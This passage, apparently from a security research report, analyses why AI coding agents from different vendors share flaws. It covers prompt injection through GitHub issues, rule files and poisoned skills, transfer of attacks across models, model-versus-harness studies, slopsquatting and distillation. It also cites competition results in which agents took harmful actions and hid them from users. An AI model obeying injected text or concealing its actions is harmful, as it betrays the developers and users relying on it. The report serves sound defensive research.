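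The consequences differed by vendor. Security Arsenal's *Claude Code & Gemini CLI Prompt-Injection Attack* (2026) reports that an outsider could run code on the machines behind Anthropic's and Google's repositories, and could take over the agent's next scheduled run on OpenAI's. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD (CVE-2026-54316, CVE-2026-12537)* reports that Codex carried an attacker's instructions from one workflow run to the next, and that Gemini CLI acted on a project file before its sandbox was ready. Google fixed the Gemini CLI flaw in version 0.39.1. PointGuard AI found no confirmed widespread exploitation at the time of disclosure.

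So the three products shared one design, but each vendor had to repair its own code. The more general fix is to separate reading from acting. An agent without credentials can read the issue and choose from a short list of labels, and an ordinary program with credentials can then apply the label. For larger tasks, the workflow can wait until a maintainer starts it. BestHub also recommends that workflows permit only named tools and network destinations, since a list of forbidden commands will always have gaps. Anthropic fixed the Comment and Control flaw in November 2025, but Novee's study includes Anthropic's agent too, so the fix seems to have closed one route and left the underlying design in place.

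### Browsers built into coding tools

Many coding tools now include a browser so the agent can preview the web application it is building, read documentation or click through an interface. Zorz lists three limits that an ordinary browser enforces: a web page can't run commands on the computer, a local file can't read the user's other files, and only the browser controls what the address bar shows.

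Vendors loosened these limits so that the agent could preview local projects or read open tabs. That is fairly safe when the browser shows the developer's own work, but much less safe when the page comes from a website or a downloaded project. On 29 October 2026, Forever Security reported that one of the three limits had failed in each of five products, a pattern it calls EMBRACE. Cornelißen gives the vendors' responses.

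| Product | What a page or local file could do | Reported in 2026 | Status at the end of October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Read other files on the disk | 27 July | Unfixed; OpenAI says it is working on a solution |
| Visual Studio Code | Read other files on the disk | 10 September | Report declined; unfixed |
| Claude Desktop | Read other files on the disk | 23 July | Report declined, but a matching one accepted; no fix announced |
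| Cursor | Lead the agent to run a command | 10 September | Fixed on 1 October |
| GitHub Copilot | Display a false address | Fixed before any report | Fixed on 13 October in 1.1.29 |

Forever Security sells monitoring for AI agents, so its report is partly advertising, as Cornelißen notes, but the technical documentation is detailed enough to follow. The figure of "five products" counts products with any loosened limit. For the narrower property "a local file can't read files elsewhere on the disk", Forever Security's findings contain three failures.

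Even those three differ. Codex had no folder limit at all. Visual Studio Code and Claude Desktop confined a page to its project folder but didn't apply the limit to everything the page could start. Two teams working separately are more likely to both omit a check than to both leave the same gap in one, so it's worth looking for a library or example that Visual Studio Code and Claude Desktop share. Cursor derives from Visual Studio Code, but the flaw that Forever Security found in Cursor concerns a different limit, so Cursor probably didn't inherit that flaw.

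A vendor can fix all of this by starting with an ordinary browser's limits and making narrow exceptions. For example, it can serve a preview through a local web server so that the page has no more access than any other web page. The vendor also has to label page content as untrusted when passing it to the agent.

Anthropic declined Forever Security's report of 23 July but accepted an equivalent one that Noma Security filed the next day, which is a reason not to infer too much from a refusal.

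Standalone browsers with built-in agents have related problems. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes attacks that resemble cross-site scripting and cross-site request forgery, in which one site interferes with what a user does on another. Web developers spent years building defences against both, but the new browsers don't isolate the agent well enough to benefit from them.

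### An agent that avoided a common flaw

The security company Adversa AI reported in its mid-2026 GuardFall research that ten of eleven open-source agents, all except Continue, relied on inadequate text checks of commands.

Continue, the one exception among the eleven agents, shows that the flaw was avoidable, since its developers worked in the same market as the other ten teams and faced similar demands from users. But avoiding it may still have been hard. If the eleven agents were a random sample, the true failure rate among such products could plausibly be anywhere from about 59 to nearly 100 percent. If the rate were ten in eleven, the chance that six separately built products would all have the flaw would be more than half.

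A single exception also can't establish why Continue did better. Its developers may have recognised the danger, or they may have chosen a safer method for an unrelated reason. The project's commit history and design discussions could help to show which, since a team that recognised the danger would probably have written about it. An investigator should also check whether the protection makes Continue less convenient to use. If its users have to approve many more commands, the other ten teams may have deliberately accepted the risk to avoid this, but if users notice no difference, those teams more likely missed the problem.

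The ten can fix the flaw without adopting Continue's design. A command's effects are hard to predict from its text, so an operating-system sandbox is safer than a text check.

### Why separate teams chose alike

Most explanations of these cases account for either why the vendors built the same feature or why they left out the same safeguard, but not both.

User demand explains the tools' shared features better than their shared flaws. Competing vendors sell to the same developers, who want agents that know the project, install extensions and handle bug reports overnight. But demand doesn't explain Plugin4Shell. Customers who used pinned plugins wanted the guarantee that the missing comparison would have given them, and they would never have noticed the comparison running. Demand better explains folder trust, where the safeguard is extra prompts that users dislike.

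Release pressure alone should make different teams forget different things, so it doesn't explain well why their tools share flaws. It also can't explain decisions that vendors made after reading a report. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google considered Mindgard's findings on folder trust and kept the behaviour, and Microsoft did the same with the browser in Visual Studio Code. Release pressure could still explain why a team skipped a small check. Cursor's almost daily releases, for example, leave little time for security review. OpenAI's failure to answer Forever Security for three months looks more like a sign of an overloaded team than a deliberate decision.

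Some of the safeguards were missing because old software behaves in ways that few programmers remember. Examples include file links, which caused the GhostApproval flaws, and Git's flexible handling of names. Teams fail at the same point because they call the same old function and make the same natural assumption about its result. This explanation fits Plugin4Shell better than any other. Although Git could be considered a shared component, like MCP, the safeguard belongs in the harness, which can identify the commit the reviewers approved. Git's flexibility is useful to other programs.

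The best-documented explanation is that vendors trust the workspace in their threat models. A threat model is a developer's account of who might attack a product and what the attacker controls. If a vendor assumes that the user controls everything in a trusted folder, a malicious settings file or preview page doesn't count as an attack. Vendors gave this reason in their replies to Mindgard and Forever Security. It explains why the safeguard was missing and why some vendors later declined to add one.

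But those replies came after the reports, and a vendor might find the argument convenient even if nobody had thought about the matter when writing the code. Anthropic answered two equivalent reports in opposite ways, which suggests that the boundary isn't firm even within one company. The explanation also fits the public workflows poorly, because a stranger's issue was never part of a folder that the user had agreed to trust.

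So the explanation varies from case to case. Trust in the workspace probably explains most of the folder-trust flaw and some of the browser flaws, while Git's old behaviour probably explains most of Plugin4Shell. The automated workflows look like a response to demand, and their defaults let strangers start an agent whose credentials suited trusted maintainers. Release pressure may have contributed in every case, but it is the hardest explanation to test because outsiders seldom know what a team would have done with more time.

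### Evidence of imitation

Vendors may also have copied these choices from a market leader. Codex borrowed names from Claude Code, so imitation does happen, but an investigator still has to show that a particular flaw spread this way.

As with copied code, the best clues are arbitrary details, such as file names, default values and the wording of prompts. For plugins, the evidence slightly favours separate work. HOL's *Scanner quick start*, the manual for a tool that checks plugins, lists different package files for each of six coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. This is weak evidence because a team can rename a file while borrowing everything else. Gemini CLI's different variant of Plugin4Shell is better evidence, at least for Gemini CLI. The other three may still have influenced each other, or they may all have used Git in the most obvious way.

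Dates can rule out imitation as well as copying. For closed products, an investigator has to rely on release notes and old versions, which show when a feature appeared but not when the team designed it.

Later changes can also be evidence of copying. If the market leader redesigns its trust prompt and three rivals make the same unusual change within two months, with no new attack or customer complaint to explain it, they are probably watching the leader. The evidence is weaker if they then ignore the leader's next change. Design documents or interviews with the developers would be the most direct evidence, although few companies would want to admit publicly to copying a vulnerable feature.

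A shared specification can make it harder to tell whether a flaw came from separate design choices. Vaughan reports that OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS, Vercel and Cursor's maker, Anysphere, published a common plugin format, Agent Plugins 1.0, on 6 August 2026. The format is an unlikely source of Plugin4Shell, because AIR Security published Plugin4Shell only six weeks later and it also affected Anthropic and Google, which were not among the format's publishers. But developers who adopt the format will no longer decide separately how to package plugins, so an investigator comparing their products in 2027 will need to know which parts of each installer are older than the specification.

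If rivals copied a flaw from Claude Code, an investigator should first test the products that followed it most closely, and the rivals may also copy the fix. If each team made the mistake independently, similarity to Claude Code doesn't help predict which products have the flaw, so the investigator needs to test every product with the feature.

### Long-known types of weakness

Two studies from 2026 help show how much of this is specific to AI. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, which found no new weakness types in 295 advisories, also examined a random sample of 100 in detail. Two annotators labelled each with risks from a widely used list for language-model applications. They assigned supply-chain risk to 44, excessive agency (too much power for the model) to 20 and prompt injection to 18. Thirty-seven advisories had more than one label. In a typical combination, an attacker's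 text influences the model, the program fails to check the model's output, and a tool then acts on it. The advisory records only the last step, usually as an ordinary command injection.

*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test. Five researchers reviewed 2,888 recorded vulnerabilities in 230 open-source AI components and judged whether an attack on each one needed a language model to do something. Only 41 (1.4 percent) met that test. Another 75 were in systems that use language models but didn't depend on the model's behaviour.

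Most of the 41 flaws also belong to old types. Four kinds of injection account for 27. In 20 of those, the model wrote code or an expression that the program then ran, and in the other seven it wrote a database query. Programmers have known for decades not to run text from an untrusted source, but here they seem to have trusted the model's output as if their own program had produced it.

The two studies started from different populations, which helps explain why one links prompt injection to 18 percent of its sample while the other finds that only 1.4 percent of flaws need the model at all. The 295 advisories all mentioned something connected with language models, while Ma and colleagues began with every recorded flaw in their components, many of which do other kinds of machine learning. The annotators could also label a risk as present without deciding whether the attack depended on it.

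Familiar weakness types are easier to repair, because most of the fixes already exist and reviewers can start from the standard CWE list. They are less helpful for tracing causes, because these mistakes are so common that finding the same one in several tools is only weak evidence of a shared source.

"No new weakness types" also partly reflects how people file advisories. Reporters choose a type from an existing list, so they tend to file a new mechanism under the nearest old name. Both studies cover only recorded flaws in open-source software, which leaves out closed products such as Cursor and Claude Desktop. They also undercount the kind of flaw this investigation is about, because there may be no advisory when a vendor treats a risky design as intended behaviour or repairs it quietly, as Cursor did with its browser.

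## Tracing flaws to the models

Two agent tools can fail alike even if their vendors share no code, protocol or design decision, because their models respond to the same text in the same way. This happens when both tools use the same model, and also when the models come from different companies. Investigators then have no faulty file to compare, so the evidence has to come from experiments that give several models the same input, or put one model into several harnesses, and count the failures.

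Models can also spread flaws through the code they write. If several vendors build their products with coding assistants, a mistake those assistants tend to make can end up in each product as an ordinary bug.

### Why models from different companies make the same mistakes

The leading companies train their models in similar ways. They start with large collections of public text that overlap heavily, so an insecure example from a popular tutorial is probably in most of their training data. Nearly all the models use the same basic neural-network design, the transformer. In the next stage, post-training, the companies use similar methods to teach the models to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Some developers also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. The new model can learn the stronger model's mistakes along with its skills, even if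 the two come from different companies.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) uses multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 12.7 percent for random choices.

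Having the same maker explains only a little of why models make the same errors. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, two models from one company agreed on their errors 6.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, and two models with the same base architecture 7.6 points more often. On Helm, sharing a company added only 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered more there, and the most accurate models had the most similar errors, even when different companies had made them. A vendor that uses another leading supplier's model as a second opinion may therefore get the same errors again.

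In one unusual case on Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that the two models are related, but so many identical arbitrary choices are evidence of a common source, just as the same misspelled comment in two files would be.

For most pairs, the 60 percent figure is harder to interpret, because random choice is a low baseline. Exam writers include wrong answers that look right. If one wrong option attracts 70 percent of those who miss a question and the other two attract 15 percent each, two people who miss it will agree about 54 percent of the time even if they have nothing in common. A mistake in the answer key would also make good models appear to share an error. Jo and colleagues, whose first dataset had the same number of questions, found that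 most of the models' excess agreement disappeared once they accounted for question difficulty.

A later study of forecasting has a similar problem. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean they rose and fell exactly together. Spiro contrasts this with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If half of the events happened, two forecasters who tossed separate coins for each event to choose between 40 and 60 percent would have errors that correlate at about 0.96. Much of the 0.77 could therefore come from the shared outcomes.

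The evidence on code is more direct. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2024) compared GPT-4's correct solutions to programming problems with people's published solutions. The model's solutions used a narrower range of algorithms, and changing its randomness settings or instructions did not restore the variety. The researchers suspected that the cause was post-training, which rewards the answers people prefer. The narrowing has benefits, since the model's code was more often correct and efficient, but the researchers warned that it could also lead to similar vulnerabilities at many companies.

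These studies give us good enough reason not to treat models from different companies as independent. They don't show how much of the similarity comes from training text, architecture, post-training or distillation, and Spiro explicitly leaves that question open.

### Why prompt injection crosses vendors

Prompt injection would affect models from different vendors even if those models shared no training text, because every model receives instructions and data in one stream. In *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to this shared architecture rather than to a bug in any one product.

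So every vendor starts with the same exposure, but injections succeed far more often against some models than others. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October, an AI judge found that 19.6 percent of injection attempts succeeded on average. The rate was 41.9 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 8.4 percent for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. However, Haiku's resistance came with a drop in completed tasks, from 75.0 percent normally to 52.6 percent under attack.

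General ability doesn't explain such gaps. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) ran Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol in the Codex harness. Both passed 97.2 percent of the ordinary versions of the tasks, but the share of attacks that succeeded differed by 39.3 percentage points.

The most detailed evidence on transfer comes from a public competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, which included coding, calling tools and operating a computer. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the model took a harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. Every model failed sometimes, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

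The researchers then ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. Transfer was highly asymmetric. The 44 attacks in this set that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time on every other model. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never succeeded on Opus 4.5 but succeeded 25 to 64 percent of the time on other vulnerable models.

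Dziemian and colleagues infer that an attack that overcomes thorough safety training exploits a more general weakness in how models follow instructions. That is plausible, but participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next. Some of the attacks that broke Opus 4.5 may therefore have started out as attacks on other models, which would make them look more transferable than they are. Participants also knew exactly which action they had to cause and could see the conversation, so the success rates are higher than an ordinary attacker could expect.

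One participant submitted a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. This is strong evidence that one attack idea can work on models from different vendors, but the 63 attacks should not be counted as separate discoveries.

If an injection works on a robust model, most weaker models probably have the same problem, and an investigator testing other products should check those built on them promptly. If the injection was found on a weak model, a robust model may resist it but still be vulnerable to a better one. In either case, a single failed attempt is weak evidence that a product is safe, since many of the competition's successful attacks did not work reliably even when the researchers repeated them on the same model. An attack that works half the time has a 1 in 32 chance of failing five times in a row.

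An agent can also pass a test only because it never read the hostile text. *SkillHarm* (Ning, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight combinations of model and harness against poisoned skill files. In many of the attacks that appeared to fail, the agent had not opened the poisoned file, and the success rate was much higher when it had. A tester should check the agent's log before recording that a product resisted an attack.

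The asymmetry also appears in complete agent tools. *Trojan Horse* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used a related attack, in which a project contains disguised harmful code that the agent runs during a normal task. Data-stealing attacks developed against Claude Code succeeded 78.6 percent of the time on three other tools, while attacks developed against those three succeeded only 32.3 percent of the time on Claude Code. The first figure is based on only 14 attacks. Each tool also ran a different model, so the difference could come from either the models or the harnesses.

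### Counting the attacks needed to break a group of models

Transfer rates describe pairs of models, but an attacker may care more about how few attacks would be enough for the whole market. In October 2026, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, proposed a measure of this. For a given pool of models and a chosen share of it,

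systemic adversarial robustness = (fewest distinct attacks that together break at least that share) ÷ (number of models in the pool)

Suppose a pool contains six models, A to F, and an attacker has three attacks. The first breaks A, B, C and D, the second breaks D and E, and the third breaks only F. Breaking the whole pool takes all three attacks, so its systemic robustness is 3/6. Breaking five of the six models takes only the first two, so the value at that level is 2/6. For the whole pool, the value would be 1/6 if one attack broke all six models and 6/6 if every model needed its own attack, so a low value is a sign of monoculture.

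By design, the measure does not account for how hard each attack is to find. Six very secure models could score 1/6 because they share one obscure weakness, while six insecure models could score 6/6 because each has a different flaw.

Finding the true minimum is impractical for language models, because nobody can list every possible attack. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues estimate it step by step. They search for an input that breaks as many models as possible, set those models aside, and repeat the search on the rest. The resulting count can never be below the true minimum, but it can be above it. They prove that if each search finds an attack at least a fraction α as good as the best available, the count is at most

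1 + (ln τ)/α

times the minimum, where τ is the number of models to break. For eight models and a perfect search, with α = 1, the count could still be about three times too high. In practice, nobody knows α.

A test using this method on 20 small models that recognise handwritten digits suggested that distillation makes models' weaknesses more alike. After all 20 had trained on labels from the same teacher model, it took fewer attacks to break 85 percent of them, although each model on its own was about as hard to break as before.

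The researchers then trained two pools of language models on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, and afterwards on outputs from Claude Opus. (The paper mostly gives the Opus version as 4.6, but sometimes as 4.5.) The table shows the average number of attacks needed to break every model in a pool.

| Pool | Original models | After training on DeepSeek-R1 | After further training on Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
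| Large (8 models from 5 developers) | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |
| Medium (5 Qwen models and 1 Llama model) | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |

Both pools became easier to break, but at different times. DeepSeek-R1's outputs accounted for most of the large pool's decline and Claude's for most of the medium pool's, so neither teacher was consistently worse.

The decline may not all come from weaknesses inherited from the teacher. Further training can also weaken a model's refusals in general, and if every model becomes easier to break, each attack will tend to break more of them even if they share no particular weakness. In a third pool, of ten small models, systemic robustness at 85 percent coverage fell by 15.0 percent, while the models' average individual robustness fell by 5.3 percent. The larger fall in systemic robustness is consistent with inherited weaknesses but doesn't prove them. A better comparison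 would use models trained the same amount, each with a different teacher.

The experiments tested jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model answer a harmful request. They used small, openly available models, with no harness, tools or injected documents. The results support the idea that distillation can spread a weakness between developers, but they don't show how many injections it would take to compromise Cursor, Codex and Claude Code. Nobody seems to have calculated that number, which would require a record of which attacks work on which products, much like the one from the injection competition.

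### Separating the model from the harness

If Cursor fails with one model and GitHub Copilot passes with another, the result doesn't show whether the harness or the model made the difference. An investigator can find out by running each model in each harness with the same attacks, which is possible because many agent tools let users choose the model.

An early example is *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which introduced AIShellJack, a system for measuring prompt injection in coding editors. It contains 314 attacks, each hidden in a file of coding rules that a developer might download. The researchers asked the assistant to do an ordinary programming task and logged the commands it ran. For one TypeScript project, they tried two models in both Cursor and Copilot. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

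| Tool | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 69.1 | 76.8 | 73.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | 52.2 | 41.1 | 46.7 |
| Average | 60.7 | 59.0 | |

On average, changing the tool moved the success rate by about 26 points, while changing the model moved it by less than 2. The average for the models is small because two opposite effects partly cancel. Replacing Claude with Gemini raised the rate by 7.7 points in Cursor and lowered it by 11.1 in Copilot, so Claude was safer in Cursor and Gemini was safer in Copilot.

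Copilot ran inside Visual Studio Code, and Cursor derives from the same editor, so editor code is unlikely to explain the 26-point difference between them. Permission prompts can't explain it, because the researchers turned on automatic approval in both products. The instructions, context and tools that each harness gives the model are more likely causes.

The comparison is limited because it covers one project, Liu and colleagues ran each test only once, and both models date from 2025. They also counted an attack as successful even if the assistant ran only part of the intended command, though a manual check found that 89.6 percent of the successes were complete.

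Two later, larger studies found that the model matters far more than the harness. Yang and colleagues replayed their poisoned projects across four harnesses and several models. Changing the model inside one harness moved the attack success rate by 22 to 31 points, while changing the harness around one model moved it by at most 9.1. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate stayed between 27.6 and 29.4 percent in every harness. *ShellBench* (November 2026) studied safety failures during everyday tasks instead of attacks. Across 55 combinations of eleven models with harnesses, the choice of model accounted for 75.5 percent of the variation in failure rates, and the choice of harness for 4.7 percent.

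Other studies point the opposite way. In *HarnessRisk* (2026), the same model was more than four times as vulnerable in one harness as in another. The ranking of the models also changed with the harness. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did best in Nanobot, while MiniMax M3 did best in OpenClaw and Hermes. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) tested the same model on an identical project in Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. In some tests, the attack succeeded ten times out of ten in one harness and never in the other, but which harness was safer depended on the attack. Claude Code's pause before an action helped in some cases, and Copilot's security-minded instructions helped in others.

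The studies disagree partly because they report results in different units. A rise from 5 to 20 percent is fourfold but only 15 percentage points, so a large ratio in one study can be compatible with a small difference in another. The choice of models also matters, because a share of variation, such as the 75.5 percent in *ShellBench*, depends on how much the models in the study differ. Some of the eleven models in *ShellBench* failed more than twice as often as others, whereas AIShellJack compared two leading models of the same period. Adding one poorly designed harness to *ShellBench* would also raise the harness's share without changing any of the models.

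The more important difference is whether the flaw is in the model or the harness. Some attacks succeed only if the model misjudges what it reads, so the model's training largely decides the outcome. Others work through the harness's own code. *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* (2026) studied malicious updates to hooks, which are scripts that a harness runs automatically at certain moments. The model can affect whether a hook is triggered, but the harness then runs the script by itself. A safer model would do almost nothing about this flaw, since changing the model made no difference in Codex CLI and very little in OpenClaw and Claude Code, where the standard deviation between models was 1.1 and 2.5 points respectively.

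It also isn't clear which models depend most on their harness. *V³AST-Bench* found that the choice of harness affects stronger models more than weaker ones. But in the experiment by Yang and colleagues, Opus 4.8 was the hardest model to attack and among the models whose results varied least between harnesses. The ranking of the harnesses also changes with the test. Claude Code had the lowest rate of successful attacks in Yang and colleagues' experiment but the highest rate of safety failures in *ShellBench*.

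None of these studies gives an answer that applies to every flaw, so an investigator has to test the flaw in question with at least two models in each of at least two harnesses, running each combination several times. If one model fails in every harness, its maker should be told, and retraining may help. GLM-5.3, for example, failed on about half as many of the poisoned projects as GLM-5.2. If one harness fails with every model, the harness vendor has to repair its code. If only one combination fails, a change to either the model or the harness might be enough, and both companies need to know.

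### When models write the agent tools

Testing models and harnesses in different combinations reveals flaws in how a finished product behaves, but it can't show whether a model wrote the faulty code. A vendor may now use the same assistant to write a feature, review it, and write its tests. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) argues that a blind spot shared by all three stages can go undetected.

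The argument applies Littlewood and Miller's formula to a builder and a reviewer instead of two programming teams. If the reviewer tends to overlook mistakes on the same tasks where the builder tends to make them, more flaws get past review than if the two failed independently. This is likely when both are the same model, because a model that treats a piece of code as normal when writing it will probably treat it as normal when reviewing it.

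Ghanem proposes measuring this with a coincident-failure ratio, the observed rate of undetected flaws divided by the rate expected if failures were independent. Suppose an assistant introduces a flaw in 10 percent of tasks and, when reviewing code, misses 20 percent of flaws planted by other people but 60 percent of its own. If its coding and reviewing failures were independent, 2 percent of tasks would end with an undetected flaw. The rate is instead 6 percent, so the ratio is 3. If the same assistant also writes the tests, and these miss 80 percent of the remaining flaws, 4.8 percent of tasks still ship with a flaw. That rate would be 0.4 percent if review and testing each missed 20 percent of flaws independently.

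Those numbers are only an illustration, and Ghanem calls the claim about all three stages a hypothesis that nobody has yet measured directly. There is better evidence for parts of it. Ron and colleagues' coding agents, for example, repeated one another's geometry mistake. Ghanem also cites a study of twelve models on 224 problems, in which combining five programs by majority vote gave less than half the improvement expected if their errors were independent. In another study, nine models wrote about 331,000 C programs, at least 62 percent of which were vulnerable, and the models made broadly the same errors.

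Using a model from another company as the reviewer may help less than the vendor hopes, since the leading models make similar errors. A conventional code analyser or a mathematical proof is more independent, because it checks the code against fixed rules rather than what a model has learned to treat as normal. But it covers only the properties that someone specified. If nobody wrote down that a tool must ask again after a project's settings change, no analyser will detect the omission. People can supply the missing requirement, though they also lose some independence if they read the model's verdict before forming their own.

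Invented package names are the clearest sign that different models make the same mistake when they write code. Assistants sometimes tell a developer to install a package that doesn't exist. An attacker who notices can register the name and publish malicious code under it, a practice known as slopsquatting. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five recent models and found 104 names that all five invented, 88 for Python's package registry and 16 for JavaScript's npm. An attacker who registered just one of these names could therefore reach users of all five models.

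Agreement on a made-up package name is better evidence of a common source than agreement on a multiple-choice answer, because there are so many possible names. That source may be training data rather than one model copying another. Tutorials often refer to a package by an informal name, and several companies may have trained their models on the same tutorials. Models also extend naming conventions too far. For example, JavaScript's Ember framework has internal modules whose names look like installable packages. The security company Socket reviewed the shared npm names and found six that an attacker couldn't exploit, four of them because the Ember project controls that group of names.

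Switching models when the first one fails is a poor safeguard if the two are related. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a larger Llama model resolved only 14 of 85 cases that a smaller one had failed to resolve, and the two often invented the same names. The researchers recommend a second model from a different family but did not test one. Five models had 104 names in common, which suggests that switching families would not solve the problem completely.

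Attackers can also provoke such inventions. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) found that hostile text developed against one agent also worked on agents with other models and harnesses. More capable models were more susceptible, so waiting for better models may not help. Checking that a package exists doesn't help either once an attacker has registered the name. A harness could instead ask for approval before installing any package new to the project.

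To find out whether a model wrote a flaw into several agent tools, an investigator can try to reproduce it. For the folder-trust flaw, that would mean asking several coding assistants to write the code that stores a user's approval of a project, without mentioning that the settings might change later. If most of them leave out the second check, for changed settings, the assistants are a plausible source of the flaw. If most include it, the vendors' engineers probably chose to leave it out themselves. The investigator should use models from the time when the vendors wrote the code, because newer ones may have been trained on published reports about the flaw. The result would still be circumstantial, since human programmers might leave out the same check. The vendors' development records would be better evidence, because they may show who or what wrote the lines.

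## Estimating how much of the ecosystem one flaw can reach

After tracing a shared flaw to its cause, an investigator has to estimate how many people one attack could affect. Security researchers debated much the same question in 2003, when nearly everyone used Microsoft Windows. The arguments on both sides also apply to agent tools.

### The argument over Windows

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) warned that Windows had become a monoculture, a population of systems so alike that one attack works on most of them. Windows made up 94 percent of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. Two recent worms, Nimda and Slammer, had spread quickly because the next machine they reached was very likely to be running Windows too.

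Their argument depends on the difference between redundancy and diversity. A company with a spare server can cope with a random breakdown, because the spare will probably still work. But an attack that stops the first server will also stop an identical spare, so the spare only helps if it is a different kind of system. They proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a government or a critical industry.

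Critics replied that diversity is expensive. RedMonk's *monoculture or mass hysteria* (2003) argued that patching and careful configuration also reduce the risk of mass failure, and that a company with two operating systems has to watch for vulnerabilities in both. The Slammer worm supports both sides, since a patch that would have stopped it had been available for six months, but many people hadn't installed it. Businesses mostly sided with the critics. Three years later, eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* reported that they still expected diversification to cost more than it was worth.

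Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report, later conceded much of this in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010). He accepts that experts can secure one system better than less skilled staff can secure two, that two systems provide little diversity, and that an attacker can choose the weaker one. Even identical software runs behind different firewalls and with different settings. The Storm worm, for example, infected between one and ten million of more than a billion possible victims, or about 1 percent at most. Likewise, the number of copies of an agent tool is a poor guide to how many an attack would reach.

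In 2007, the US Air Force planned to put almost identical software on all its new desktop computers. It asked for a workshop on the plan, and Ken Birman and Fred Schneider of Cornell University wrote it up. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) divides attacks into three types. Configuration attacks exploit mistakes in how a machine is set up, technology attacks exploit errors in the software, and trust attacks exploit assumptions about which machines are trustworthy. Giving every machine the same expert-secured configuration protects against configuration attacks but makes technology attacks worse, because every machine has the same software errors. Mixed systems make trust attacks worse, because one weak machine can let an attacker into the whole network.

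The workshop advised the Air Force to go ahead but to add artificial diversity, which randomly rearranges each copy of a program in memory so that an attack is likely to crash it instead of taking control. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) defended the same combination. However, the workshop had no data on how common each type of attack was, and it named easier patching as a benefit without studying it. Artificial diversity would also do little for most of the flaws in agent tools, because rearranging memory doesn't stop a prompt injection or correct a misleading file link.

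Later evidence supports parts of both positions. Geer, Jardine and Leverett (2020), in *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk*, separate the chance of an attack, the chance that it succeeds and the damage it does. Concentration attracts attackers. In one model they cite, malware authors have no reason to target Apple's computers until Apple has about a sixth of the market. But large suppliers can also defend their users better. For example, an antivirus company with more users sees new malware sooner. When an attack on a dominant supplier does succeed, it does far more damage. Geer and his colleagues chose their examples largely because good data existed, so the paper can't establish how large these effects usually are.

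The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index measures concentration by adding up the squares of the market shares in percent. A market of ten agent tools with 10 percent each would score 10 × 10² = 1,000, well below the 2,500 that marks a very concentrated market. But if all ten used the same MCP kit, the score for kits would be 10,000, the maximum. An investigator should therefore measure concentration in whichever layer contains the flaw. There is no accepted threshold above which a market counts as a monoculture, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Risks Associated with IT Monoculture Needs Further Examination*.

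### When the best choice for each is worse for all

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that a monoculture can make ordinary decisions worse, even if the shared system is more accurate than anything its users have on their own. People in the Windows debate had assumed that a monoculture does harm only when something goes wrong.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest remaining candidate on its list. A firm can either rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same list.

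Suppose three people apply, one of them excellent and the other two almost worthless. In the Mallows model, one of several models of imperfect ranking that Kleinberg and Raghavan discuss, each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a fixed factor. If that factor is 0.5 for a firm's own ranking and 0.45 for the algorithm's, the excellent candidate comes first 57.1 percent of the time on the firm's list and 60.5 percent on the algorithm's. The table shows each firm's chance of hiring that person.

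| Choice | Chance of hiring the excellent candidate |
|---|---|
| Both firms use their own rankings | 44.2% each |
| One firm switches to the algorithm | 46.5% for that firm, 43.0% for the other |
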